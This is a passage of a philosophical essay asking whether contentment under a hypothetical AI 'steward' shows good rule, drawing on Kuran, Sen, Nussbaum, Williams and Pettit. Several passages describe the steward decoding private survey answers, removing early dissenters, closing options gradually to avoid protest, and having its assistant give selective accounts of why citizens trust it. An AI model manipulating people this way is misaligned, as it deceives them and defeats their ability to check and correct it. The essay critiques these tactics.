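Even a perfect list experiment would only show what people privately think. Kuran's model takes private preferences as given, so it doesn't distinguish preferences formed by watching the government's record from those formed by watching its television channel. He knows that leaders can change private preferences, and writes that Ayatollah Khomeini persuaded Iranians from almost every walk of life that they would be better off under an Islamic government. But a secret ballot would have counted the people Khomeini persuaded in the same way as everyone else.

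Putin's 81 per cent is open to the same doubt. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, note that the Kremlin manages his image with heavy propaganda in the state media. Russians who believe the propaganda approve of him sincerely, so a list experiment would not detect a lie in their answers. Reports of high approval may themselves raise approval. In a Russian experiment, people who received unfavourable information about Putin's popularity supported him less, and a list experiment suggested that the drop in support was sincere.

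If the steward's schools make sincere approval as common under bad rule as under good, a private yes is no better evidence of good rule than a yes given out of fear in a country where everyone is frightened. Similar results from the list experiment and the direct question would show only that people were not lying, though an observer might find them reassuring.

An AI steward could also take away the privacy that a list experiment depends on. Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport their views only when four conditions hold. They must have in mind a person or group that might learn their answer, believe that this person or group can work it out, know which answer is preferred and expect to suffer for giving another. A list experiment is designed to remove the second condition by asking only how many statements a respondent agrees with, not which ones. This works if the interviewer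 doesn't know her views on the harmless statements, such as whether she prefers tea or would like to live by the sea. But the steward's assistant has talked to her every day for years and probably knows both. If she answers "two" and the steward knows that she agrees with exactly two of the harmless statements, it can work out that she doesn't support it.

Other techniques hide answers better. For example, a respondent can toss a coin in private, say yes if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails. Knowing her tastes wouldn't help the steward decode her answer, but it may not need to if it can infer her opinion of the government from what she tells the assistant about other things. Even if it can't, believing that it can is enough to make people cautious. The researchers in China worried about a milder version of this problem. They treated their estimates as upper limits on support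 because respondents may have suspected that the state was monitoring them online.

A steward that can read private attitudes could also prevent the kind of collapse that exposed the East European governments. Among Kuran-style citizens with preferences from 1.0 down to 0.1, the cascade began with the one person willing to dissent before anyone else did. If the steward finds her early and wins her over or moves her to another town, the other nine stay silent, even though four of them still want to replace it and it has stopped punishing dissent.

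## The view that satisfaction adapted to poor options is weak evidence

The people who no longer want to choose their own town stopped wanting that choice only after they lost it. A secret ballot would correctly count them as sincere supporters of the steward's housing policy, because they are neither lying nor afraid. But several philosophers and economists think that satisfaction that developed this way is weak evidence of whether a policy is good.

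### The fox and the grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster gave the standard account in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox wants some grapes, finds that he can't reach them and decides that they are sour. Elster thought the fox's opinion can't justify keeping the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. In his view, a theory on which only satisfying desires matters gets this wrong, because it implies that the fox loses nothing when he is denied grapes he no longer wants.

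Elster objects to how the fox's preference arose. A drive that the fox didn't notice or control made him stop wanting grapes. A Stoic may also end up wanting only what he can have, but he sets out to change his desires and knows why. Elster calls this character planning and has no objection to it. Two women who say they are happy in their assigned towns could therefore have adapted in different ways. One may have worked at caring less about where she lives, while the other noticed one day that she had stopped thinking about the coast.

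Learning also differs from adaptation. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and learned that she prefers the country will probably still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available. An adaptive preference tends to change with the options, so people like whichever place they are living in. This suggests testing for adaptation by restoring the lost option and seeing whether the person wants it again.

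Elster also has a test that needs no experiment. If someone wants to do something and is free to do it or not, necessity can't have shaped her want. A woman who wants to stay in a town she could leave tomorrow hasn't merely resigned herself to it. Someone may still have talked her into staying, but Elster treats wants that someone else deliberately induces as a separate category. A steward could produce adaptive preferences without trying to influence anybody, just by closing off options because of their cost.

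### Widows who didn't complain

Amartya Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, was less concerned with people who, like the fox with the grapes, had once wanted something better than with people who had never expected it. Deprived people may not know that their society could be different, or may think that it never will be. It then makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, since this saves them from constant disappointment. Sen warns that a lack of protest against an inequality is not evidence that the inequality doesn't exist. Deprived people often come to accept an unequal order as legitimate, which helps it to last.

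Sen's most striking example comes from Singur, near Calcutta, where the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed health in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the survey as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) gives the figures Sen relied on. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows. No widows chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words. Yet widows in India tended to be worse off than others in nutrition and health.

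If the widows were as unwell as the widowers reported being themselves, about 94 per cent of the sick widows must have said they were fine, even if every widow who complained really was sick. The likelihood ratio of a widow's saying she was well would then be at most 1.06, so her answer would have been almost no evidence that she was well.

But these figures don't show that the widows had adapted. Some may have known that they were ill and thought it unwise or improper to tell a stranger, which would be closer to Kuran's preference falsification. The widowers may also have been older or sicker than the widows, if the healthier widowers had remarried. And the argument compares what these widows said with what is generally true of widows. Ideally, it would compare their answers with a doctor's examination of the same women.

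### Kerala and Bihar

Sen (2002) gives another example in *Health*, a BMJ editorial. Kerala had the highest literacy in India and the longest life expectancy, at about 74 years, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness, even among people of the same age. Bihar, where schools and clinics were poor and lives were short, had the lowest rate. Americans reported still more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. Anyone who relied on self-reports would have to conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three.

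The life expectancies in the editorial's charts date from the mid-1990s and the Indian illness rates from the mid-1970s, so the comparison is less exact than it looks. But *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) found that the pattern persisted in national surveys from 1953 to 2014, with reported illness well above the national average in Kerala and far below it in Bihar.

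Sen's explanation is that people with more schooling and better clinics are more likely to recognise an illness as something a doctor could treat. If so, disadvantaged people within India should report less illness than others. Subramanian and colleagues tested this in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (2009) and found the opposite. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, the odds of reporting an illness in that study were about 1.5 times as high for people with no formal education as for those with more. Srinivasan and colleagues got a similar result from the 2014 survey. But *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023) cites Indian surveys in which richer people report more illness than poorer people, although poorer people die younger.

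The result for education is less damaging to Sen than it seems. Suppose that 10 per cent of educated people are ill and all of them say so, while 30 per cent of uneducated people are ill and only half of them say so. A survey would find illness in 10 per cent of the educated and 15 per cent of the uneducated, so the uneducated would report more illness even though half of theirs went unreported.

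Researchers can check self-reported health by examining the people who answer the survey. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared Indians' answers about hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that the answers substantially understated both conditions. That supports Sen's claim that reports can be far too favourable. It doesn't show that anyone had given up wanting to be healthy, because a person can have high blood pressure for years without feeling it. Bihar's low figures may likewise owe more to ignorance than to adaptation. Both have the same effect on how much to trust a citizen's satisfaction, but a blood-pressure test can correct ignorance within a minute.

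### Which adaptations are bad

Nussbaum thinks Elster's account condemns too much. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off for it. She wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people who want that, or want to be basketball stars, eventually settle for something they can do. They all adjusted to what is possible without planning to, just as the fox did, and nobody thinks anything has gone wrong.

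She argues that they differ from serfs who don't aspire to political equality because the serfs have given up something that people have a right to. We can't tell which adaptations are bad just from how a preference arose, so we also need an account of the goods that matter most. Hers is a list of central capabilities, the things a person should be able to do or be, such as being well nourished and safe from violence.

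Her best example is a group of women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh. They were severely malnourished and their village had no reliable clean water, but they apparently felt no anger and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Then a government programme taught them about health and sanitation. They began to protect their food from flies and to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They became much more discontented, but they would not have chosen to go back.

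A satisfaction survey would have recorded the programme as a failure. The programme is also awkward for Nussbaum, because here too a government changed what people wanted, and afterwards they were glad. A steward could say the same of its schools. Nussbaum can answer that the women now wanted things that are good for anyone, and that they could compare the two ways of living because they had experienced both. The steward's former pupils can't make that comparison because they have lived only one way.

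In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader also judges adaptation by its effect on flourishing, but she is more cautious about what an outsider can infer. She considers a preference adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and we think she wouldn't have formed it in better conditions. A woman's preference for eating last and least because her family expects it might meet all three criteria. Khader treats that suspicion as a reason to talk to the woman, not as permission to overrule her, partly because she may be making a sensible trade that the outsider hadn't noticed. The suspicion also doesn't imply that she lacks self-respect or can't think for herself.

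However, an observer can use a list of goods to decide whose satisfaction to trust only when she knows which of those goods people have. If she already knows that a village lacks clean water, she doesn't need the villagers' satisfaction to judge whether it is well governed. Their satisfaction would be most useful as evidence when she doesn't know their circumstances.

### People who know what they are doing

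The philosopher Harriet Baber argued in 2007 that most people said to have deformed preferences don't have them. One of Nussbaum's cases is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln for less than men earned for lighter work and didn't complain. Baber replies that people can put up with a bad deal without preferring it. Someone like Jayamma takes the best option she has and would take a better one if it came along, so the fault lies in her options rather than her preferences.

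Donald Bruckner went further in 2009 and defended preferences that really have adapted. People have limited time, so it is often rational to pursue what they can get and stop longing for what they can't. He proposed that an adapted preference is worth pursuing if the person who has it endorses it on reflection. A man who loves his northern town, knows how he came to love it and is glad that he does would meet this condition.

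Both arguments seem largely right, but neither makes the man's satisfaction good evidence about the steward. Bruckner asks whether the man has reason to go on living as he does, and someone who makes the best of things would probably be just as satisfied under a worse policy. Baber's argument even gives the observer a reason for doubt. If Jayamma accepts her wages only because she has no better option, her acceptance is evidence about her alternatives and very little evidence about whether the wages are fair.

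Uma Narayan's 2002 objection is harder to answer. She discusses women of the Pirzada community in Old Delhi, who live in seclusion and veil in public. They said that veils were hot and awkward, and they minded how little schooling and freedom of movement they had. They also valued seclusion as a mark of modesty and of their families' religious standing. Narayan argues that they couldn't keep that standing without the veil, so they bargained for what they could get and knew what they were giving up. An outsider who attributed their acceptance to conditioning would have missed that they had already named most of the drawbacks.

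The women Narayan describes could give a good account of their situation, but a survey that asked only how satisfied they were with seclusion, on a scale from 0 to 10, would have missed most of it. If the steward's citizens are bargaining in the same way, a single approval question won't reveal it. Someone may approve of the steward because it keeps the hospitals open, while resenting the rule that sends her son to another town. Asking what she would change, and what she would give up to change it, could reveal that resentment.

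### The insult to the satisfied

Nussbaum herself reports the charge that feminists who question women's satisfactions are brainwashing people who already have their own ideas of what is right. A satisfied citizen living under the steward could make the same complaint. She says her life is good, and a stranger tells her that her opinion doesn't count because she has adapted. If she says she has thought about it carefully, he can put that down to adaptation too. Nothing she says could change his mind, so he has stopped treating her as someone who might know something he doesn't.

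Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and non-disabled people often explain this away as making the best of a bad situation. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that this explanation is circular. An observer who calls a deaf woman's satisfaction adaptive must already believe that deafness is bad for her, so he can't use the label to defend that belief against her testimony. The same reasoning would let people who disapprove of homosexuality dismiss the testimony of contented gay men.

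Panel studies, which survey the same people for years, offer a partial check on whether satisfaction returns to its old level whatever happens, which would support the sceptics. Some participants become disabled during the study. In 2007, Richard Lucas reported on 679 such people in a German panel, followed for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and on a smaller British group. Their life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, who also used British panel data, estimated in 2008 that people recover about 30 per cent of the lost satisfaction after a severe disability and 50 per cent after a moderate one.

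The two studies disagree about how much people adapt, but in both, people adapt only partly. These respondents were willing to say their lives had got worse, which makes it harder to dismiss a disabled person who says hers is good. Some of the fall in satisfaction may come from losing a job or from inaccessible buildings, so it doesn't prove that disability itself is bad for people. Panels of this kind also provide little evidence about people disabled from birth, who have no earlier answers to compare.

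### When to discount a favourable report

Barnes's argument suggests a rule that avoids most of the insult. An observer should discount a favourable report only if they have a separate reason to think the person would have given it even under bad conditions. A low opinion of her way of life isn't such a reason, and neither is her satisfaction alone.

The diagnostic tests in India give a separate reason to discount people's testimony, because they found hypertension in people who said they didn't have it. The village in Andhra Pradesh gives another, because women who had not complained about the water began to do so once they learned that it could be better. The panel studies of disability point the other way. People whose circumstances got worse generally said so, and an observer who still wants to discount their testimony needs other evidence.

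The rule applies to particular answers, so it doesn't require dismissing everything a person says. The women in Andhra Pradesh were poor judges of whether they were malnourished, but they surely knew how far they walked for water and whether anyone in the village had ever seen a doctor. A good survey would ask about those things as well.

The view also treats complaints differently from reports of satisfaction. Suppose that 1 per cent of widows complain when they are well and 5 per cent when they are ill. If a widow says she is fine, the odds that she is ill barely change, because 99 per cent of healthy widows and 95 per cent of ill ones would say the same. If she complains, those odds are multiplied by five. Where adaptation keeps most people quiet, the few complaints therefore deserve more attention than their number alone would justify.

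Nussbaum observes that privileged people get used to being looked after and may be unusually discontented when it stops. A steward facing protests could use this to argue that its citizens are spoiled and that their anger is not evidence of bad government. By the same rule, it would need separate evidence that they would be just as angry under good government.

### A steward that narrows options slowly

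The hardest case for the rule is a steward that takes options away a few at a time. Suppose people can choose among 100 towns and the steward closes five to newcomers each year. Suppose also that the number of towns people expect moves halfway each year towards the number open the year before, and that their dissatisfaction equals the gap between the number they expect and the number they have. The table compares this with closing all 100 towns at once.

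| Year | Towns still open under gradual closure | Dissatisfaction under gradual closure | Dissatisfaction if all close in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 7.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 75 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Total dissatisfaction over the years is 200 points whether the towns close all at once or slowly. But if people protest only when dissatisfaction passes 30 points, closing every town at once leads to two years of protest, and closing them slowly leads to none. In the slow closure, the number of open towns falls from 50 to zero between years 10 and 20, while the satisfaction figures stay the same.

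Real people probably adapt less completely than this. If they adapt as people did in the disability studies, half or more of the loss would last, and satisfaction would drift downwards over the twenty years. The decline would be easy to miss because each year's fall would be small and the steward could blame it on the weather or the price of food.

The satisfaction figures in the table stay flat while half the options disappear, so satisfaction is not responding to the options. This is a separate reason to discount it, as long as someone has recorded how many towns were open. An observer with only the satisfaction figures would see nothing wrong.

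Elster's test could then show whether people still want the choice. The steward could let 1,000 randomly chosen young adults pick their own towns, assign another 1,000 as usual, and ask everyone two years later which system they prefer. The delay matters because people who have never had a choice may need time to find out what it is good for. If each group mostly prefers the system it got, the answers may reflect little more than attachment to the familiar, as with the students who kept their mugs and chocolate bars. If most of the assigned group also want to choose, their years of reported contentment were a poor guide to what they wanted. If most of those who chose would rather have had the steward decide, that is much better evidence for its policy than thirty years of tenants' reported satisfaction.

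## The view that acceptance produced by power does not count

Elster set aside wants that someone else deliberately induces. The philosopher Bernard Williams was especially concerned with beliefs induced in this way. He held that people's acceptance of a ruler gives the ruler no authority if the ruler's own power produced that acceptance. If the steward runs the schools, most of its 90 per cent approval might not count.

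*In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams 2005) holds that the first task of any state is to provide order, safety and the conditions for cooperation. A state that keeps order through terror becomes part of the danger it was supposed to remove. So a state that claims authority over people owes each of them a justification of its power. Williams calls this requirement the Basic Legitimation Demand. He contrasts such a state with Sparta, which openly treated the Helots it had enslaved as enemies and claimed no authority over them. At one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the Helots when they took office. Unlike Sparta, a steward claims that its citizens would be wrong to disobey, so it has to tell them why.

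A powerful ruler could train people to accept almost any explanation. Williams therefore adds his critical theory principle, under which acceptance does not count if it is "produced by the coercive power which is supposedly being justified". He admits that it is hard to decide what "produced by" covers.

Nussbaum needed a list of goods to decide whose satisfaction to doubt. Williams wanted a criticism that didn't depend on the critic's own values, so he relied only on the idea that coercion can't justify itself. Critics object that he brings in moral claims anyway. Hall (2015) rejects this charge in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*.

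### Power over what people want

The political theorist Steven Lukes described this kind of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Political scientists had mostly looked for power in open disputes, where one side gets its way over the other's objections. Some had also counted the power to keep an issue from coming up for decision. Lukes added a third dimension, securing people's compliance by shaping their beliefs and desires so that they have no objections.

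Suppose the steward wants to close a village hospital. It could overrule the villagers at a public hearing, or never hold a hearing. It could also spend ten years teaching them that sensible people go to the city for treatment. The villagers might then ask for the closure themselves, and someone looking for conflict would find none.

Power is difficult to prove when nobody objects, because one has to show what people would have wanted without it. Lukes discussed Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. The comparison suggests that the company's power delayed action in Gary. It doesn't show that the company changed what people wanted, since some may have wanted clean air and thought it pointless to ask. If a steward governed every city, there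 would be no city outside its influence to use for comparison.

### Williams's test, step by step

Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, proposed asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. He couldn't reject every belief that someone's power had produced, because schools teach true things to children who have no choice about attending.

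He imagines the disadvantaged members of a society working through this in stages. Under a steward, their reasoning would go roughly as follows.

1. They believe that the steward's distribution of power and advantages is basically just.
2. They realise that they believe this only because the steward's schools taught them to.
3. They realise that the schools have the authority to teach this only if the system is just, because that authority comes from the system.
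4. They see that there are good explanations of why the schools teach it which don't require it to be true.

By the fourth stage they have lost their reason for the belief. Nobody needs to have lied to them, because their teachers may have learned the lesson the same way and sincerely believe it.

Williams goes further and says that the system is unjust, and was unjust even while everyone accepted it. The disadvantaged already knew that their rulers were better off. Once the justification fails, all they can see is one group using its power over another.

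This seems most convincing when the rulers obviously profit from their position. An AI steward might have enormous power but no land or money, so citizens who realized that its schooling had shaped their approval might conclude only that they didn't know whether it ruled well. But they would no longer have a reason to think it was entitled to rule them.

### True beliefs from interested sources

One objection is that Williams commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from. A drug company profits when people believe its vaccine works, and the vaccine may well work. Likewise, the steward may be just even if it trained its citizens to think so.

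Williams can accept all of this, because his test concerns whether people have a reason for the belief. The fourth step can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. If the schools are 99 per cent likely to teach that the steward is just, whether or not this is true, the ratio is 1 and hearing the lesson is no evidence that the steward is just. If the same schools are 95 per cent likely to teach a law of physics when it is true and 1 per cent likely when it is false, the ratio is 95 and the lesson is evidence for the law, even though pupils could skip neither lesson.

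In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, Newey (2019) worries that the principle would condemn far too much education. Schools teach obedience in many ways besides citizenship classes. He argues that such teaching doesn't obviously invalidate people's acceptance of the norms they learn, any more than forcing children to learn Boyle's law invalidates the law.

Williams's partial answer was that there is no obvious reason to teach children mathematics or geography unless it is probably true, and that the lessons give pupils some idea of how to find out such things without the teacher. Under Boyle's law, for example, halving the volume of a gas at a constant temperature doubles its pressure. A pupil can check that with a syringe and a pressure gauge, but there is no similar way to check whether the steward deserves her loyalty.

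Civic education is a harder case, because most people in democracies also learned at school that their system of government was legitimate. Much of what a civics course teaches, such as how a law is made or where to find a hospital's death rates, can pass the test. Even the claim that the system is legitimate may have other support, since opposition parties and foreign newspapers are eager to point out what the school left out. The test most undermines a belief when people's only reason for holding it is that someone with power over them taught it. A steward's schools would do better on the test if they showed pupils how to find evidence against the steward.

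### Consent that comes afterwards

The steward could reply that its former pupils now consent to their schooling. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, argued that a person's actual consent, even if it comes later, can justify interfering with her for her own good. Gerald Dworkin had already suggested something similar about parents, who in effect bet that their child will come to see that they were right.

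This creates a problem when the interference itself produces the consent. A steward could give dissenters a drug that made them approve of having been drugged. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, counts mind control among the four most serious objections to relying on later consent. His general reply is that such objections also apply to consent given beforehand. That seems right here, because a surgeon could hypnotise a patient into signing a form before an operation, and that consent would be worthless even though it came first. A steward in power for twenty years could produce both kinds of consent, since its schools would have shaped the people who approve of last year's policies and agree to next year's.

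Chwang also distinguishes consenting to something from being glad that it happened. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You can be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for the bag. For Chwang, consenting afterwards means not minding, in the sense of giving up your claim to compensation. The man who met his wife in the northern town may be very glad he went and still think the steward had no right to send him, and a survey that measured only gladness would not detect that objection.

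In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that nothing makes a person's own life better unless she endorses it. Forcing a man to pray doesn't improve his life if he sees no value in prayer. Dworkin also required the endorsement to be genuine, since a ruler could otherwise justify the force by saying that the man will see the value after a few years of praying. Endorsement is not genuine if the methods that produced it made the man less able to reflect on whether the change was good. Dworkin thought that threats of punishment have this effect even when the conversion is sincere.

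He did allow parents to make a child practise music. The child will probably agree later that it was worthwhile, and loses little if she doesn't. This seems a good defence of the violinist's parents, but a weaker one of the steward's schools. She can stop playing if she decides that her lessons were a mistake, but someone who decides the same about the steward's schooling still has to live under the steward.

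### Loyal insiders

Williams meant the critical theory principle to identify subtle forms of coercion. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that it actually detects epistemic circularity, which is relying on a source to establish that the source is reliable. Coercion and circularity often occur together, but he gives an example in which they don't.

Aytac considers a ruler who discriminates against one group, the outsiders. Everyone else comes to identify with the ruler, and these insiders accept the ruler's justification only because of that shared identity. Their acceptance fails Williams's test because the ruler's power produced it. But Aytac defines domination as rule through open or subtle coercion, and the ruler used that power against the outsiders. He therefore concludes that the insiders are biased but not dominated. He compares them to a woman who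 becomes careless about walking home at night after hearing that the police have arrested an attacker, since the arrest affected her beliefs without anyone coercing her.

His revised principle discounts acceptance only if the power in question is its sole cause and the ruler exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept. This seems an improvement if the question is whether the ruler is coercing the insiders. But their approval is still very weak evidence of good rule, even if nobody has coerced them, because they would probably feel just as loyal to a ruler who governed badly and discriminated in the same way.

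The exception would probably not help an AI steward much. In Aytac's example, the ruler may be as deluded as the insiders, but he counts it as domination when a government uses its coercive power to keep information from people and thereby manipulates them. A steward that talked to its citizens every day would usually know far more than they did about why they were loyal, and could use that knowledge to keep them loyal.

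### When the steward explains your beliefs to you

Newey also doubts that we can say what people would believe in the hypothetical situations such tests rely on. If the steward indoctrinated a citizen in childhood, we can imagine lives without the indoctrination in which she rejects the steward, and others in which she supports it anyway, perhaps because her parents do. Newey thinks people's existing politics will decide whether they regard her acceptance as real.

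That is a serious problem for anyone who asks what she would believe if the steward had never influenced her. Williams's question is easier to answer because it doesn't change her past and only adds an accurate account of it. In principle, someone could give her that account and see what she says.

But her answer would depend on her other beliefs, as Williams recognised. If she relies on all her current beliefs, almost anything will pass the test. She might read that the steward designed the syllabus to make her loyal, and think that this is what a caring ruler would do. If she has to use an outsider's standards, the test will show little more than that the outsider disagrees with her. Williams suggests that people start with their own beliefs and gradually criticise them. He observes that in closed societies, outside influence often starts this process.

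The steward could prevent this by supplying its own account of why people trust it. Suppose a woman of thirty asks her assistant why she trusts the steward. The assistant tells her that hospital waiting times fell throughout her childhood and that she sensibly concluded the steward rules well. This may be true, but the assistant might leave out that the steward rewrote the history syllabus when she was seven. She has tried to do what Williams recommended, and may now trust the steward even more. But if the assistant's account would reassure nearly as many people under a bad steward as under a good one, her trust is almost no evidence that this steward rules well.

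Newey calls a ruler's attempt to justify its power a power loop when the attempt is itself an example of that power. The assistant's answer fits this description. The justification may still succeed, and the woman may have had excellent reasons to trust the steward all along. To find out, she would need a copy of the old syllabus that the steward couldn't have altered. The steward's assurance that its archive was complete wouldn't be enough.

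### Claude's endorsement of its constitution

AI companies face the reverse of this problem, because they shape the models whose approval they might want to cite. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and character it wants its Claude models to have, and it also trains Claude on the document. A model that praises the constitution is therefore in much the same position as a pupil who praises the steward's schools.

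Anthropic says in the constitution that training shapes Claude's endorsement of the document, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as "strong evidence that we have got things right". Williams's principle is stronger, because under it such acceptance wouldn't count at all towards justifying the power that produced it. Anthropic is also writing about evidence, whereas Williams was mainly concerned with authority.

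The company still hopes that Claude will hold these values as its own, and says that everyone's character comes from somewhere. Skinner made much the same point about people. Under Ronald Dworkin's condition, it would also matter whether the training left Claude able to reflect on the values and reject them.

Anthropic also wants to know where Claude disagrees, and says this could change its decisions. Disagreement would probably be more informative than praise, because Claude's training pushes it towards agreement. It would be less informative if Anthropic had also trained Claude to voice some disagreement. Claude can learn how it got its values, as Williams's test requires, but much of what it knows about this comes from documents Anthropic wrote.

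## The view that no amount of contentment justifies unchecked power

Suppose the steward's citizens know exactly how its schools shaped them, nobody is afraid, and nearly everyone still approves of it. Their approval might pass Williams's test, but republicans would object to the steward's power. In political philosophy, republicans hold an idea that goes back to ancient Rome, that being free means having no master, and even a perfectly content person can have one.

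The usual example is a contented slave. If people are free when they can do what they want, an enslaved man who wants to leave is unfree. His owner could make him free by letting him go, but also by getting him to stop wanting to leave. With no unmet desires, the man would count as free even though his owner could still sell him. The same problem arises if we measure how well someone treats him by how many of his desires are satisfied.

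### How slaveholders produced contentment

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, wrote in *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845) that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". When Douglass was a boy in Baltimore, Hugh Auld stopped his wife from teaching him to read, saying it would make him discontented. Douglass learned anyway, and Auld was right, because thinking about his condition tormented Douglass, and he sometimes envied people who couldn't read.

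Slaveholders also tried to shape what enslaved people wanted. Between Christmas and New Year they gave them time off and encouraged them to get drunk, sometimes by betting on who could drink the most whisky. Douglass thought the purpose was to disgust them with freedom, so that they would go back to the fields with some relief.

Frederick Douglass noticed that better treatment made him want freedom more. He hardly thought about liberty while his life was in danger at a Baltimore shipyard, and he began planning for it again once his conditions improved. If other people reacted the same way, contentment could even be evidence of worse treatment.

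What enslaved people said about their masters was a poor guide for the simpler reason that they could be punished for complaining. Colonel Edward Lloyd owned so many people that some didn't recognise him. He once met one of them on the road and asked whether Colonel Lloyd treated him well. The man said no, and a few weeks later Lloyd sold him to a trader from Georgia. Douglass reports that enslaved people, when asked, almost always said they were contented and their masters were kind.

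### What people said seventy years later

Between 1936 and 1938, the Federal Writers' Project, a US government jobs programme, interviewed more than 2,300 formerly enslaved people. White interviewers conducted about 1,900 of the interviews. The historian Paul Escott classified the answers in *Slavery Remembered* (1979), and the Library of Congress's *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection* gives his main figures.

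| What the formerly enslaved person said | To a white interviewer | To a black interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Their food had been good | 72% | 46% |
| Something unfavourable about their former master | 26% | 39% |

If the two groups had similar experiences and spoke openly to black interviewers, about a third of those with something bad to say about their master kept it from white interviewers. They had good reasons. They were old and poor, they lived under segregation, and many hoped the interviewer could get them a pension. Some interviewers came from families that had owned slaves. Martin Jackson, who had been enslaved, said that many old people "closes the door before they tell the truth about their days of slavery".

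Susan Hamlin's case is unusual because two interviewers from the project spoke to her separately (The Activist History Review, 2020). In History Matters' *Interview with Ex-Slave*, she mistook the white interviewer, Jessie Butler, for someone from the welfare office, and Butler didn't correct her. Hamlin had earned seven dollars a month looking after children, and her master, Edward Fuller, had kept the money. Butler asked whether that was fair, given that he fed and clothed her. "Course it been fair," Hamlin said, and she praised Fuller repeatedly.

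She told a different kind of story to Augustus Ladson, who was black. In History Matters' *Ex-Slave 101 Years of Age*, she says that her father's master whipped him, and that the next day her father took the man into the woods, tied him to a tree and gave him the same beating. That master wasn't Fuller, so she may have been sincere in praising Fuller. But someone who read only Butler's interview would have a much milder picture of what she knew about slavery.

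Escott's comparison has serious limits because interviewers were not randomly assigned. For a Yale undergraduate thesis, *I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin*, Kambhampati (2018) collected 1,463 interviews for which the interviewer's race was known. Black interviewers conducted 46 of the 50 from Florida and none of the 177 from North Carolina. Some of the difference in answers could therefore come from differences between states.

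Kambhampati also counted words for whipping, which came up 1.15 times per interview with black interviewers and 0.41 times with white ones. The thesis describes these counts as adjusted for interview length, but they match a simple average of mentions per interview. Interviews by black interviewers were over a third longer, so the ratio of whipping mentions after adjusting for length is closer to two than to three. The word "happy" was somewhat more common with white interviewers, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

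Kambhampati repeated the counts for Arkansas alone to account for differences between states. The Arkansas average implies 396 mentions of whipping to black interviewers, but the full collection, which includes Arkansas, has only 330, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The counts for "beat" and "hurt" don't have this problem. In Arkansas, those words came up 0.94 times per interview with black interviewers and 0.28 times with white ones, which suggests that Escott's gap isn't due only to geography.

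The interviews call for caution for other reasons too. The project reached less than 2 per cent of the formerly enslaved people still alive, and most of those interviewed had been children or teenagers under slavery. Some editors altered or censored what the interviewees said. The interviewer's race mattered less for some subjects, though. Herman Lantz found no evidence that it affected what people said about family relationships.

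People have nevertheless used the collection to measure how satisfied slaves were with their lives. The Library of Congress describes a 1998 course at a North Carolina community college whose instructors, members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans, claimed based on these interviews that 70 per cent of slaves had been satisfied.

The evidence against that claim is strong, but some of the affection may have been sincere. Even to black interviewers, 61 per cent of people said nothing unfavourable about their master. Some of them may have been holding back there too, and some may have been fond of him. Republicans want to explain what was wrong with slavery even for someone who was fond of her master.

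### Berlin's correction

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described a person as unfree to the extent that others prevent him from doing what he wants. He corrected this mistake in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), pointing out that if freedom depended on satisfying desires, a ruler could make people freer by conditioning them to lose the desires he had decided not to satisfy.

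Berlin's solution was to measure a person's freedom by the options open to him, whether or not he wants to take them. Someone who learns to want only what he can get may become happier or safer, but he doesn't gain any political freedom. By this measure, the steward's citizens have been less free since it began assigning towns, even though they no longer mind.

This solves the original problem, but Berlin's account still has trouble explaining why another kind of contented slave is unfree. Suppose a woman's master lets her go where she likes, work where she likes and keep her wages, and suppose he leaves all her options open and always will.

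### Pettit's kindly master

Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of the republican view, thinks she is unfree because her master could close the doors whenever he liked. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if he never does. He told Persuasion, an online magazine, that the Romans made the same point with the image of a slave whose master is kind and gentle.

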